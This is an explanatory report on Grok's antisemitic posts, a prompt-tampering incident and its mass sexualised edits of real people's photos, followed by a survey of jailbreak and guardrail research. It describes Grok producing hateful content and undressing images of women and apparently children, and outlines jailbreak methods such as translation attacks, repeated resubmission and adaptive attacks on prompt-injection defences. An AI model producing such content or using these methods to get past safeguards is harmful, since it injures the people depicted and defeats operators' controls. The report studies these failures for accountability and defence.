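The Steinberg remark is the hardest to blame on manipulation. The Forward found that it had no apparent relation to the picture, which came from a video about female soldiers. A troll account was baiting people on X, but there is no sign that it was aimed at Grok. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that the bot later brought up the name in other threads where nobody had asked about it.

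Some of the other posts described as unprompted are less clear cases. Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code, without anyone asking for it, but a user had asked for a joke about the Holocaust earlier in the same thread. Because Grok had been instructed to match the thread, that request was enough to provoke the post.

Screenshots also have limits as evidence. Mowshowitz warned that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so any example may be more engineered than it looks. People also had unlimited tries and shared the worst results. Still, he thought the trick behind "MechaHitler" was too weak to excuse Grok's answer, and doubted that it would have worked on any other model.

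Messing thought that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong" about manipulation, since jailbreaks are hard to prevent, but that manipulation didn't explain all the posts. The known examples support this, since they are mostly leading questions and open requests, with little sign of anyone working around a refusal. The hostile users chose the targets and supplied the malice, and without them there would have been no posts about Stancil, but they seem not to have needed skill.

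A week later, the new model Grok 4 gave the same name, "MechaHitler", in response to an innocent question about its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. xAI acknowledged the fault and told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### What only the company's records could show

xAI has run at least part of the first test. After deleting the instructions, it simulated the threads that had set Grok off and reported that the problem was gone. It didn't publish the results, so outsiders don't know how many threads it tried or how often the bot misbehaved in each version. An outsider could give the disclosed instructions to the same model but would lack the rest of the public bot's software, along with the many posts that have since disappeared.

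The company's logs could settle most of this. They should contain each request in full, including any invisible text, and the instructions given to the model with it. They could also show how Grok answered similar requests the previous week, and what share of the antisemitic replies on July 8 followed a neutral question.

xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Anyone with access to the logs could count how many of the posts appeared after xAI noticed the problem and before it disabled the bot.

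Sixteen members of the US Congress wrote in a letter dated July 21, 2025, and posted on the Senate's website, that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. That count isn't enough to tell whether Grok was manipulated, because users who had seen the phrase may have been feeding it back to the bot. More usefully, the members asked what xAI had tested before the May and July updates and whether it had seen warning signs.

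### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

An incident two months earlier is much easier to judge. In mid-May, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got an answer that didn't mention baseball.

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo. The person had got around the company's code review, as xAI admitted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI gave the same explanation for a reply that month in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

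In this case, the public record is enough to answer both parts of the test. Before the change, Grok would have answered the same baseball questions with information about baseball, and after the change it raised the genocide claim without provocation. Outside researchers produced similar replies by placing an instruction to treat the claim as true ahead of ordinary prompts, according to Informed Comment (2025). Nobody has published a comparable reconstruction of the July 8 posts, which depended on the content of the threads as well as on the instructions.

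xAI couldn't blame users for Grok's behaviour in May, so it blamed an unnamed insider. That may be accurate, but an employee's unauthorised change is still a failure of the operator's controls. xAI then promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. In July, unpublished instructions still reached the live bot, this time by accident, according to the company.

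### What governments did

On July 9 a court in Ankara blocked about 50 Grok posts for insulting President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, but the bot remained available in Turkey, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Prosecutors opened an investigation. The same day Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reported. The Commission called xAI to a technical meeting on July 15 but did not open a formal investigation into Grok's use on X until January 26, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

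## How much manipulation did Grok's sexualised images of real people take?

The images took very little manipulation, at least at first. When users on X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs, around New Year 2026, plain commands worked often enough that few users would have needed a trick. Evasion is more plausible after mid-January, when X had restricted such edits, but it is also harder to measure because the largest study of that period covers only successful requests.

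### From a new button to 4.4 million images

Elon Musk announced the button for editing pictures in other people's posts on December 25, 2025. X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Requests to undress people had been growing throughout December, according to AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates online platforms.

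On December 31 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many. Musk's post may not explain the whole increase, since the trend was already spreading and the new button was less than a week old.

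Just before midnight that evening, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed the bot would never do it, but it did. When she protested on X, other users asked for more explicit versions, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026).

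### How many of the images were sexualised?

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X in the 11 days from December 29. The group sorted the sample with an AI classifier and some manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It classed 12,995 of the images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 across the full set, the total given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

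For a random sample of this size, the 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way, or roughly 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000, but with so small a count the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualised image matters more than the sampling error. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing, along with sexual poses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It did not look at the requests, so it could not tell edited photographs of real people from images of people Grok had invented. The number that were NSII is therefore presumably below three million, by an unknown amount.

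Other counts are lower but of the same order of magnitude. Conger and colleagues, who counted only images of women, conservatively estimated 1.8 million, or 41% of the images. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues' figure works out at about 8,300 an hour, and CCDH's at about 11,400. The three counts are fairly close, given their different definitions and dates.

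### What users typed

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between December 25 and January 1. At least a quarter asked for an image. Nearly all the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else. Common words in the image requests included "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini". AI Forensics, which published the data, concluded that users "did not need to circumvent the system".

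Some users may have circumvented Grok's safeguards, and a list of common words would not reveal them. But people have little reason to disguise a request if asking directly works.

*Grok'd*, by the research organisation Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined a sample of 1,625 requests for abusive edits from a single hour on January 7, 72% of them aimed at women. More than half used similar or repeated wording, mostly short commands beginning with "make", "put" or "remove", and dozens were nearly identical. CIR thought a filter for key phrases could have stopped much of this quickly.

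But CIR had found the requests by searching for keywords. That method misses people who avoid the obvious words, so it exaggerates the share of plain requests. On January 9, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make CSAM with Grok, plus a method for keeping explicit images of adults from being deleted. CIR did not report how many people used them.

Reuters counted failed requests as well as successful ones, which few others have done. In ten minutes on January 2, its reporters found 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, so at least 27% of the requests fully or partly succeeded. Grok may have refused the other 74 or not answered them. Most of the requests vanished from X within 90 minutes, so Reuters may also have missed some successes.

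Ten minutes is a tiny sample, but a success rate of around one in four helps explain why people hardly needed a jailbreak. A refused user could ask again, or watch others try. In two exchanges Reuters describes, users who wanted more than Grok had given them came back with blunter requests, whereas someone trying to get past a filter would usually be less direct.

### The cases that got through in February and March

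X's January restrictions were already in force when Fontana and colleagues began collecting data. X had turned down their application for research access, so they used ten accounts of their own. At random times from February 19 to March 27, 2026, they used these accounts to open the page that lists Grok's replies and save the latest conversations, about twenty per visit.

The researchers could analyse only 50,041 of the 51,477 conversations in which Grok generated an image, because the images in the rest were no longer available.

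An open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, then checked each conversation, including the pictures, for whether the user had explicitly asked for NSII and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both conditions. One person reviewed all of these, to spare others the exposure, and confirmed 1,526. That is 3.05% of the analysable conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

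The screening may have missed more cases than a check against human judgment suggests. The model found about 98% of the true cases in the 200 conversations checked, but half of those came from the roughly 5% of the collection that it had flagged. The result probably reflects a single missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If the model missed cases at the same rate across all 47,398 unflagged conversations, there would be roughly 470 more cases and the prevalence would be about 4%. One miss is far too few for a reliable estimate, but the prevalence could be higher than 3%.

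Three of the researchers labelled the 200 conversations separately and agreed substantially (Fleiss' kappa was 0.73 for the request, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They disagreed about whether a picture was intimate and whether it showed a real person, and sometimes an earlier image in the thread was missing.

The researchers used another tool to sort the confirmed cases into eleven kinds of edit. A conversation could fall under several.

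| What the user wanted | Share of confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removed, or more skin shown | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or other people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |
| Different or more transparent material | 14.7% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |

The remaining three kinds were changes to the body, the face and the cut of a garment, each at about 10% or less. When the researchers accepted only the tool's most confident labels, the shares fell slightly and their order stayed almost the same.

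The low figure for swimwear is striking, because the bikini had been the standard request in January. After the restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, Conger and colleagues found. Users may have learned to ask for other outfits. Or they may have gone on asking for bikinis without success, in which case their requests would be missing from the data of Fontana and colleagues. (A third possibility is that the bikini craze had simply passed.)

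Users targeted a single person in 85.9% of cases, and 80.9% of the people shown presented as women. The model classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. Those last three figures are unreliable, because the model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time in a manual check. It often confused private individuals with content creators, and the researchers suspect the true share of private individuals is higher. Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often.

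### Why 3% is not a failure rate

The 3% is a share of the conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it excludes conversations in which Grok refused a request for NSII. Calculating the failure rate of the guardrails would require dividing the number of times Grok complied by the total number of requests for NSII, which is unknown.

The 3% figure is consistent with very different failure rates. If users made 3,000 requests to get the 1,526 images, the guardrails failed about half the time; if they made 150,000, about 1% of the time.

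Grok sometimes refuses in a written reply, so some of the missing refusals may be in the two million conversations that the researchers collected. Counting them would help, but it would miss any requests that Grok ignored, because the researchers collected the conversations from the page of Grok's replies.

Fontana and colleagues' 3% and CCDH's 65% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the restrictions removed nearly all the abuse. CCDH counted invented people and ordinary swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise somebody who appeared to be real. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. The best evidence of a fall is still AI Forensics' comparison of late December with mid-January, but that measured revealing clothing rather than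 consent.

### What banning users could have stopped

A company that blames its users should at least remove the worst offenders. According to the DC Attorney General, 35 attorneys general demanded in January that X act against users who had generated illegal content and report them to the authorities.

The data from February and March allow a rough estimate of how much bans could have achieved. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who asked Grok for an image. Most of these users (669) had one case each, while the other 170 were responsible for 857 cases. The nine most active users accounted for 309 of those, or about 34 each.

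Banning the 170 repeat requesters would have prevented less than 56.2% of the cases, because nobody can identify a repeat requester before the second request. The following figures assume that X spotted every case immediately and that no banned user came back.

| Rule | Cases prevented | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the nine most active users after their first case | 300 | 19.7% |
| Ban every user after a second case | 517 | 33.9% |
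| Ban every user after a first case | 687 | 45.0% |

Even the strictest rule leaves 839 cases, one per user and 55% of the total. Only a guardrail applied before publication could have stopped them.

The table understates what bans could do in one respect. Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so some users with a single confirmed case had probably made other images outside it. But in practice detection is slow and imperfect, and banned users open new accounts. The January paywall should have made that harder, since a new account needs another subscription and usually leaves billing details behind. CIR pointed this out that month, while criticising X for selling the capacity for abuse.

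Bans would probably have achieved less during the original wave. The 20,000 images in AI Forensics' sample came from about 8,500 users, an average of fewer than three each, and many people were joining in for the first time.

### How much was circumvention?

Lefkowitz's 2026 audit is the clearest evidence of deliberate evasion. It establishes that users got around restrictions with substitute terms, but its 43 incidents are all cases of targeted sexualisation, so they can't be used to estimate how common such terms were among the millions of requests. According to Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz also argued that moving image generation behind a paywall had made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

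The later data show what users wanted much better than how they asked for it. Users wanted more revealing clothing in 60.4% of the confirmed cases, but this doesn't establish that they asked for it openly. The sorting tool worked from summaries written by Qwen3.5, and a summary can make an indirect request look direct. In one example, the user asked for a dress in a see-through colour, and the summary described this as a sexualised outfit change that increased exposure.

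The selection of cases creates a further bias, because Qwen3.5 and the human reviewer both looked for explicit requests. The count could easily have missed users who got the same picture through a prompt that never mentioned anything sexual, like the one Mindgard demonstrated. Among the recorded types, costume swaps from a reference picture come closest to a disguised method, at 28.4%, but many people probably attached a picture of a costume only because it was the easiest way to show what they wanted. That figure isn't an estimate of circumvention, or even an upper limit.

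During the wave itself, the great majority of users appear to have asked openly for what they wanted. The samples from AI Forensics, CIR and Reuters have different weaknesses, but all contain mostly blunt commands, many of which Grok fulfilled. The share of requests that involved circumvention is unknown but was probably small, since there was so little to circumvent. Some users must have adapted in the weeks after the restrictions, but the published data do not show how many, so no percentage for that period is defensible.

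SpaceXSI's later complaint about circumvention may be true of some of the people in Lefkowitz's audit and some of the persistent users in the February and March data, but it poorly describes the people who typed a one-line command under Yukari's photograph on New Year's Day.

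## How reliably do guardrails resist a determined user?

Determined users have got past nearly every guardrail that researchers have tested, but some took far longer to get past than others. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute's experts needed ten minutes to break one leading system and over seven hours to break another released six months later. This supports the claim that no guardrail is perfect, but not the claim that guardrails make no difference. Most of the evidence concerns weapons and hacking, so it applies only partly to the slurs and sexualised pictures that Grok has posted on X.

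### What an attack success rate counts

Testers usually report an attack success rate. They take a list of harmful requests, try an attack on each, and have a judge decide whether the answer is prohibited. The judge is usually another AI model or a simple program, because human review is slow and expensive. The rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of requests that succeed at least once within a fixed number of attempts. The second figure is normally higher.

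An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models that anyone can download, using 50 harmful requests. One attack, which translated the requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when an AI judge also considered how specific and convincing the answer was. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers merely translated the request back into English.

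No judge was consistently the strictest. A third judge, a trained classifier, counted no successes for an attack for which the AI judge counted 56 out of 150. Pictures of real people are probably even harder to judge, since the human reviewers in the study by Fontana and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate.

The number of attempts matters as well. On one model, an attack that rewords the request led another attack by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five answers per request. (They also changed how the rewording attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.)

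Testers also need to know how a model responds without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore describes a benchmark that runs the same requests with and without a jailbreak and measures the difference, called the resilience gap. But a model that complies with plain requests can also have a small gap, because the jailbreak adds little. Grok might have scored well on such a measure around New Year 2026, when one-line commands to undress people often worked.

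Some tests use a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attacks are harder to withstand because the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds. Many studies also look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in some area. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies (2025) compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a person can reuse for harmful projects that take many exchanges with the model, rather than for a single toxic answer.

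There is no common standard for measuring how well guardrails work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, found no agreed way to compare safeguards even against biological misuse, a much-studied area. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

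### Why the number of attempts matters

If one attempt to bypass a guardrail succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is about 63%.

| Chance of success on one attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
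| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeating a harmful request can get past guardrails even when the user doesn't disguise it. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, an old model from Meta. None succeeded on a single attempt. When the researchers generated 100 answers to each request at an ordinary setting, the AI judge labeled at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Part of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 harmless answers, if its errors are independent. Researchers had introduced a similar attack in 2024, called best-of-N jailbreaking, which resubmits a request with small random changes until one version gets through.

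The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts often aren't. A word filter that blocks a request will block the identical request every time. Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, but only 43% of the requests will have succeeded after 100 attempts each. But a user who learns from each refusal improves the odds of the next attempt. An operator can also reduce k by suspending accounts that keep trying.

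When people attack models for prizes, their attempts can be far from independent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by Gray Swan, a security startup that runs such contests, lists 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people. Of those messages, 2.8% got past the guardrails. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up after a few tries. Skill must have mattered too, because the people who succeeded did so 133 times on average.

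For a platform, the expected number of successful requests is more useful to know than the chance that at least one succeeds. It equals the number of requests multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. In early January 2026, Reuters saw Grok comply, at least partly, with about 27% of a small sample of requests for sexualised pictures of real people. At that rate, Grok would post about 270,000 pictures in response to a million such requests. A guardrail that cut the rate to 1% would reduce that to 10,000, and a rate of 0.1% would reduce it to 1,000.

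In all three cases, at least one picture is practically certain to get through. Somebody will therefore always be able to post a screenshot of a failure, but nobody can tell from the screenshot whether the guardrail is good or useless. The fact that some failures are certain doesn't show that the operator could have done nothing about the other 260,000 pictures.

### How much the leading models differ

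Gray Swan tests models with both single messages and attacks spread over several turns. In its results from late 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Success rates varied more in a contest Gray Swan ran in November with 24 models, where they ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt.

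Researchers can also compare models by the cost of breaking them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources, and put them together in 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They tried these on requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

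| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 that experts chose | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds because nobody found a universal jailbreak for those models. Even if 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The test also left out adaptive attacks, which could well do better. Having experts choose the attacks was enough to raise the share of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%.

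Protection for one subject doesn't necessarily extend to others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in the earlier Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. Timm and colleagues tested the model's text answers, so their results don't give a failure rate for pictures from the @grok bot.

### Filters that read the whole exchange

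Some of the strongest published results come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which puts separate AI filters around its models. The original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses one filter to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. Both are trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about what to allow.

This division let attackers evade the filters by scattering a request through harmless material, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a filter that never saw the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this by having one filter read the request and answer together. They then reduced the computation the system needed, first by screening every exchange with a small filter and sending only suspicious ones to a larger filter,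 and later by replacing the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the signals already inside the model.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk weakness.

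| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses found | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

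The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one weakness, which took 30 hours, and no method got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. This is impressive for a system that costs so little to run, but the numbers are too small to show that it is safer than its predecessors. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four weaknesses, with roughly a 12% chance of producing one or none. The difference from the second and third versions could easily be due to chance.

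The test results also depended on who took part. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues, who all worked at Anthropic, disclose this in a footnote. The final version may also have a universal jailbreak that testers did not find.

### Attackers with time and expertise

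The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. In its tests on biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, one attack took ten minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while another took seven hours and required experts to invent a new method. A novice would presumably have needed much longer.

Protection was much weaker for other subjects. Davies, who works at the institute, compared five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute's testers also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

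More capable models did not necessarily have better guardrails. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute concluded that resistance depends mostly on the effort companies put into building and testing their defences. The evidence is a correlation across a limited set of models, but it fits the FAR.AI results, in which the cost of breaking models of the same generation differed more than a hundredfold.

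In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by trial and error) and a contest with more than 500 people. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

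Two of the twelve defences tried to make the model less likely to obey commands hidden in other material by marking or repeating the trusted instructions. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Contestants found 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against the other. For bots like Grok, which read strangers' posts, a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in those posts may stop copied attacks but do little against somebody who keeps experimenting.

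Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and in some cases access to the model's internal workings, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies can combine several. Their results are a good reason not to trust a defence just because old attacks rarely succeed against it, but they don't imply that an ordinary user of X could break the same defences quickly.

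According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers often lack a safe way to report one. When a public request on X gets past the guardrails, the operator can find it as easily as the users who copy it, so the speed of the fix matters a great deal.

### What stronger guardrails cost

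A model that refused every request would be perfectly safe by most of these measures, but it would be useless. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on risks to national security and public safety, therefore measures both whether safeguards stop harmful answers and whether they block useful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the two in one score, which gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. That weighting is a value judgement, and a company that sells a writing assistant might reasonably choose a different one.

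Filters that cover only a narrow subject need not refuse many ordinary requests. The original version of Anthropic's filters refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use commercially. In a month of testing on real traffic, the final version of 2026 would have refused 0.05% of requests, some of which may have been attacks. The new version would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, if its predecessor still added about 23%.

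A filter for NSII would probably make more mistakes. As a rough guide, blocking everything flagged by the AI model in Fontana and colleagues' screening would have stopped the 1,526 confirmed cases but also refused 1,117 of the other pictures (2.3%, compared with Anthropic's 0.05%). However, nobody had tuned the model for this job. Wrongly refusing a user's costume edit also does much less harm than letting a woman's undressed likeness appear under her own post.

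How much a filter delays a reply depends on the kind of output. Anthropic's filter checks text in small batches while the model is still writing, so users can start reading before the answer is complete. A check on a finished picture can't start until the picture has been generated. An extra second or two shouldn't matter much on X, where people expect a reply in a thread rather than an instant result.

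### From weapons to slurs and sexualised pictures

Guardrails work best on subjects where almost everyone agrees on what to refuse. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent, so a filter can be strict without blocking many legitimate requests. The UK AI Security Institute makes the same point about misuse in areas with few benign applications.

The same words can appear in hate speech, in a history lesson and in a reply that corrects the abuse. A filter that blocked every mention of Hitler would have stopped some of Grok's worst posts of July 2025, but also many ordinary answers about the Second World War. With sexualised edits, the picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A photograph of a woman in a bikini may come from the woman herself or from a stranger who wants to humiliate her. An operator can avoid guessing by refusing all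 such edits of real people, but then it also refuses adults who want edits of themselves.

Current benchmarks largely avoid these cases. Artificial Analysis covers child safety but excludes harms that depend heavily on context or judgement, and lists non-consensual sexual imagery as "future scope". None of the experiments above measured how often a determined user could get an image editor to sexualise a photograph of a real person, and the low failure rates for weapons can't be used to estimate this.

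There are reasons to expect a higher success rate for degrading pictures than for weapons advice. An attacker who wants a weapon needs a long series of accurate answers, while someone who wants to humiliate a person needs one picture. Disguising a request also does less damage to a picture than to technical advice. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had beaten older filters, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbroken model may therefore give poor advice on chemistry, but a picture obtained with roundabout wording can look just as degrading as one requested directly.

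An operator also has an advantage with pictures, since it can compare the finished image with the original photograph. Most people on X weren't determined attackers. AI Forensics recorded a drop in revealing images by mid-January 2026. The fashion may also have been fading, but the drop is what one would expect if fairly simple restrictions stopped many people who had never planned to work hard for a picture.

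## Could the operators have prevented more of it?

xAI, Grok's operator, could probably have prevented most of the sexualised pictures, because most of the people who requested them don't seem to have been trying to get around safeguards. In January 2026, after X had announced new restrictions, Grok still carried out about three quarters of the openly abusive requests that Reuters reporters sent it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. It is less clear how much xAI could have done about users who disguised their requests. What xAI could have done also matters in law, because negligence and product liability both depend partly on the alternatives a company had.

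### Warnings before the wave

Consumer groups had complained about xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, months before X added its button for editing other people's pictures. In August 2025 a coalition of fifteen groups asked officials to investigate it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Grok Imagine was then part of a standalone app, where using real photographs took some extra effort, so xAI had already released a version that made this kind of abuse harder.

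The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" and said that the company should have dealt with it before release. The office had the benefit of hindsight, but the consumer groups had said something similar beforehand.

Oregon's lawsuit of November 2026 also relies on reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child exploitation online. According to Silverman, the state says that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports from 2025 onwards, and that fewer than 13,500 were initially usable because the rest lacked information investigators needed. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon cites the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, but it could also mean that the companies were looking harder, and X Corp.'s reports need not have involved Grok. The small share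 of usable reports is more damaging, if Oregon is right. SpaceXSI says it wants the police to pursue the people responsible, but they can do little with reports that don't help identify anyone.

### What xAI changed in January 2026

xAI's early response was to call the reports of sexualised images of minors an "isolated" problem and to say it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). The changes then came in this order:

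1. Grok began telling users that image generation was only for paying subscribers.
2. On January 14, X said it had stopped the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.
3. In the middle of the month, xAI also said it had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. It did not name the places.

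Virginia, which sued on the same day as Oregon, alleges that the paywall did not stop the images and let the company profit from them, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). The paywall probably prevented some images, because a paywall reduces the number of people who can ask for them. But Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reported that in January a coalition of attorneys general was already demanding that the safeguards do more than put the abuse behind a payment.

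On January 14, Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, roughly as in R-rated films in the United States (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). This rule works only if the software can tell real people from invented ones. That is hard when a user describes someone in words, but much easier when the user supplies a photograph, because the operator can assume that the person in it is real and accept an occasional mistake.

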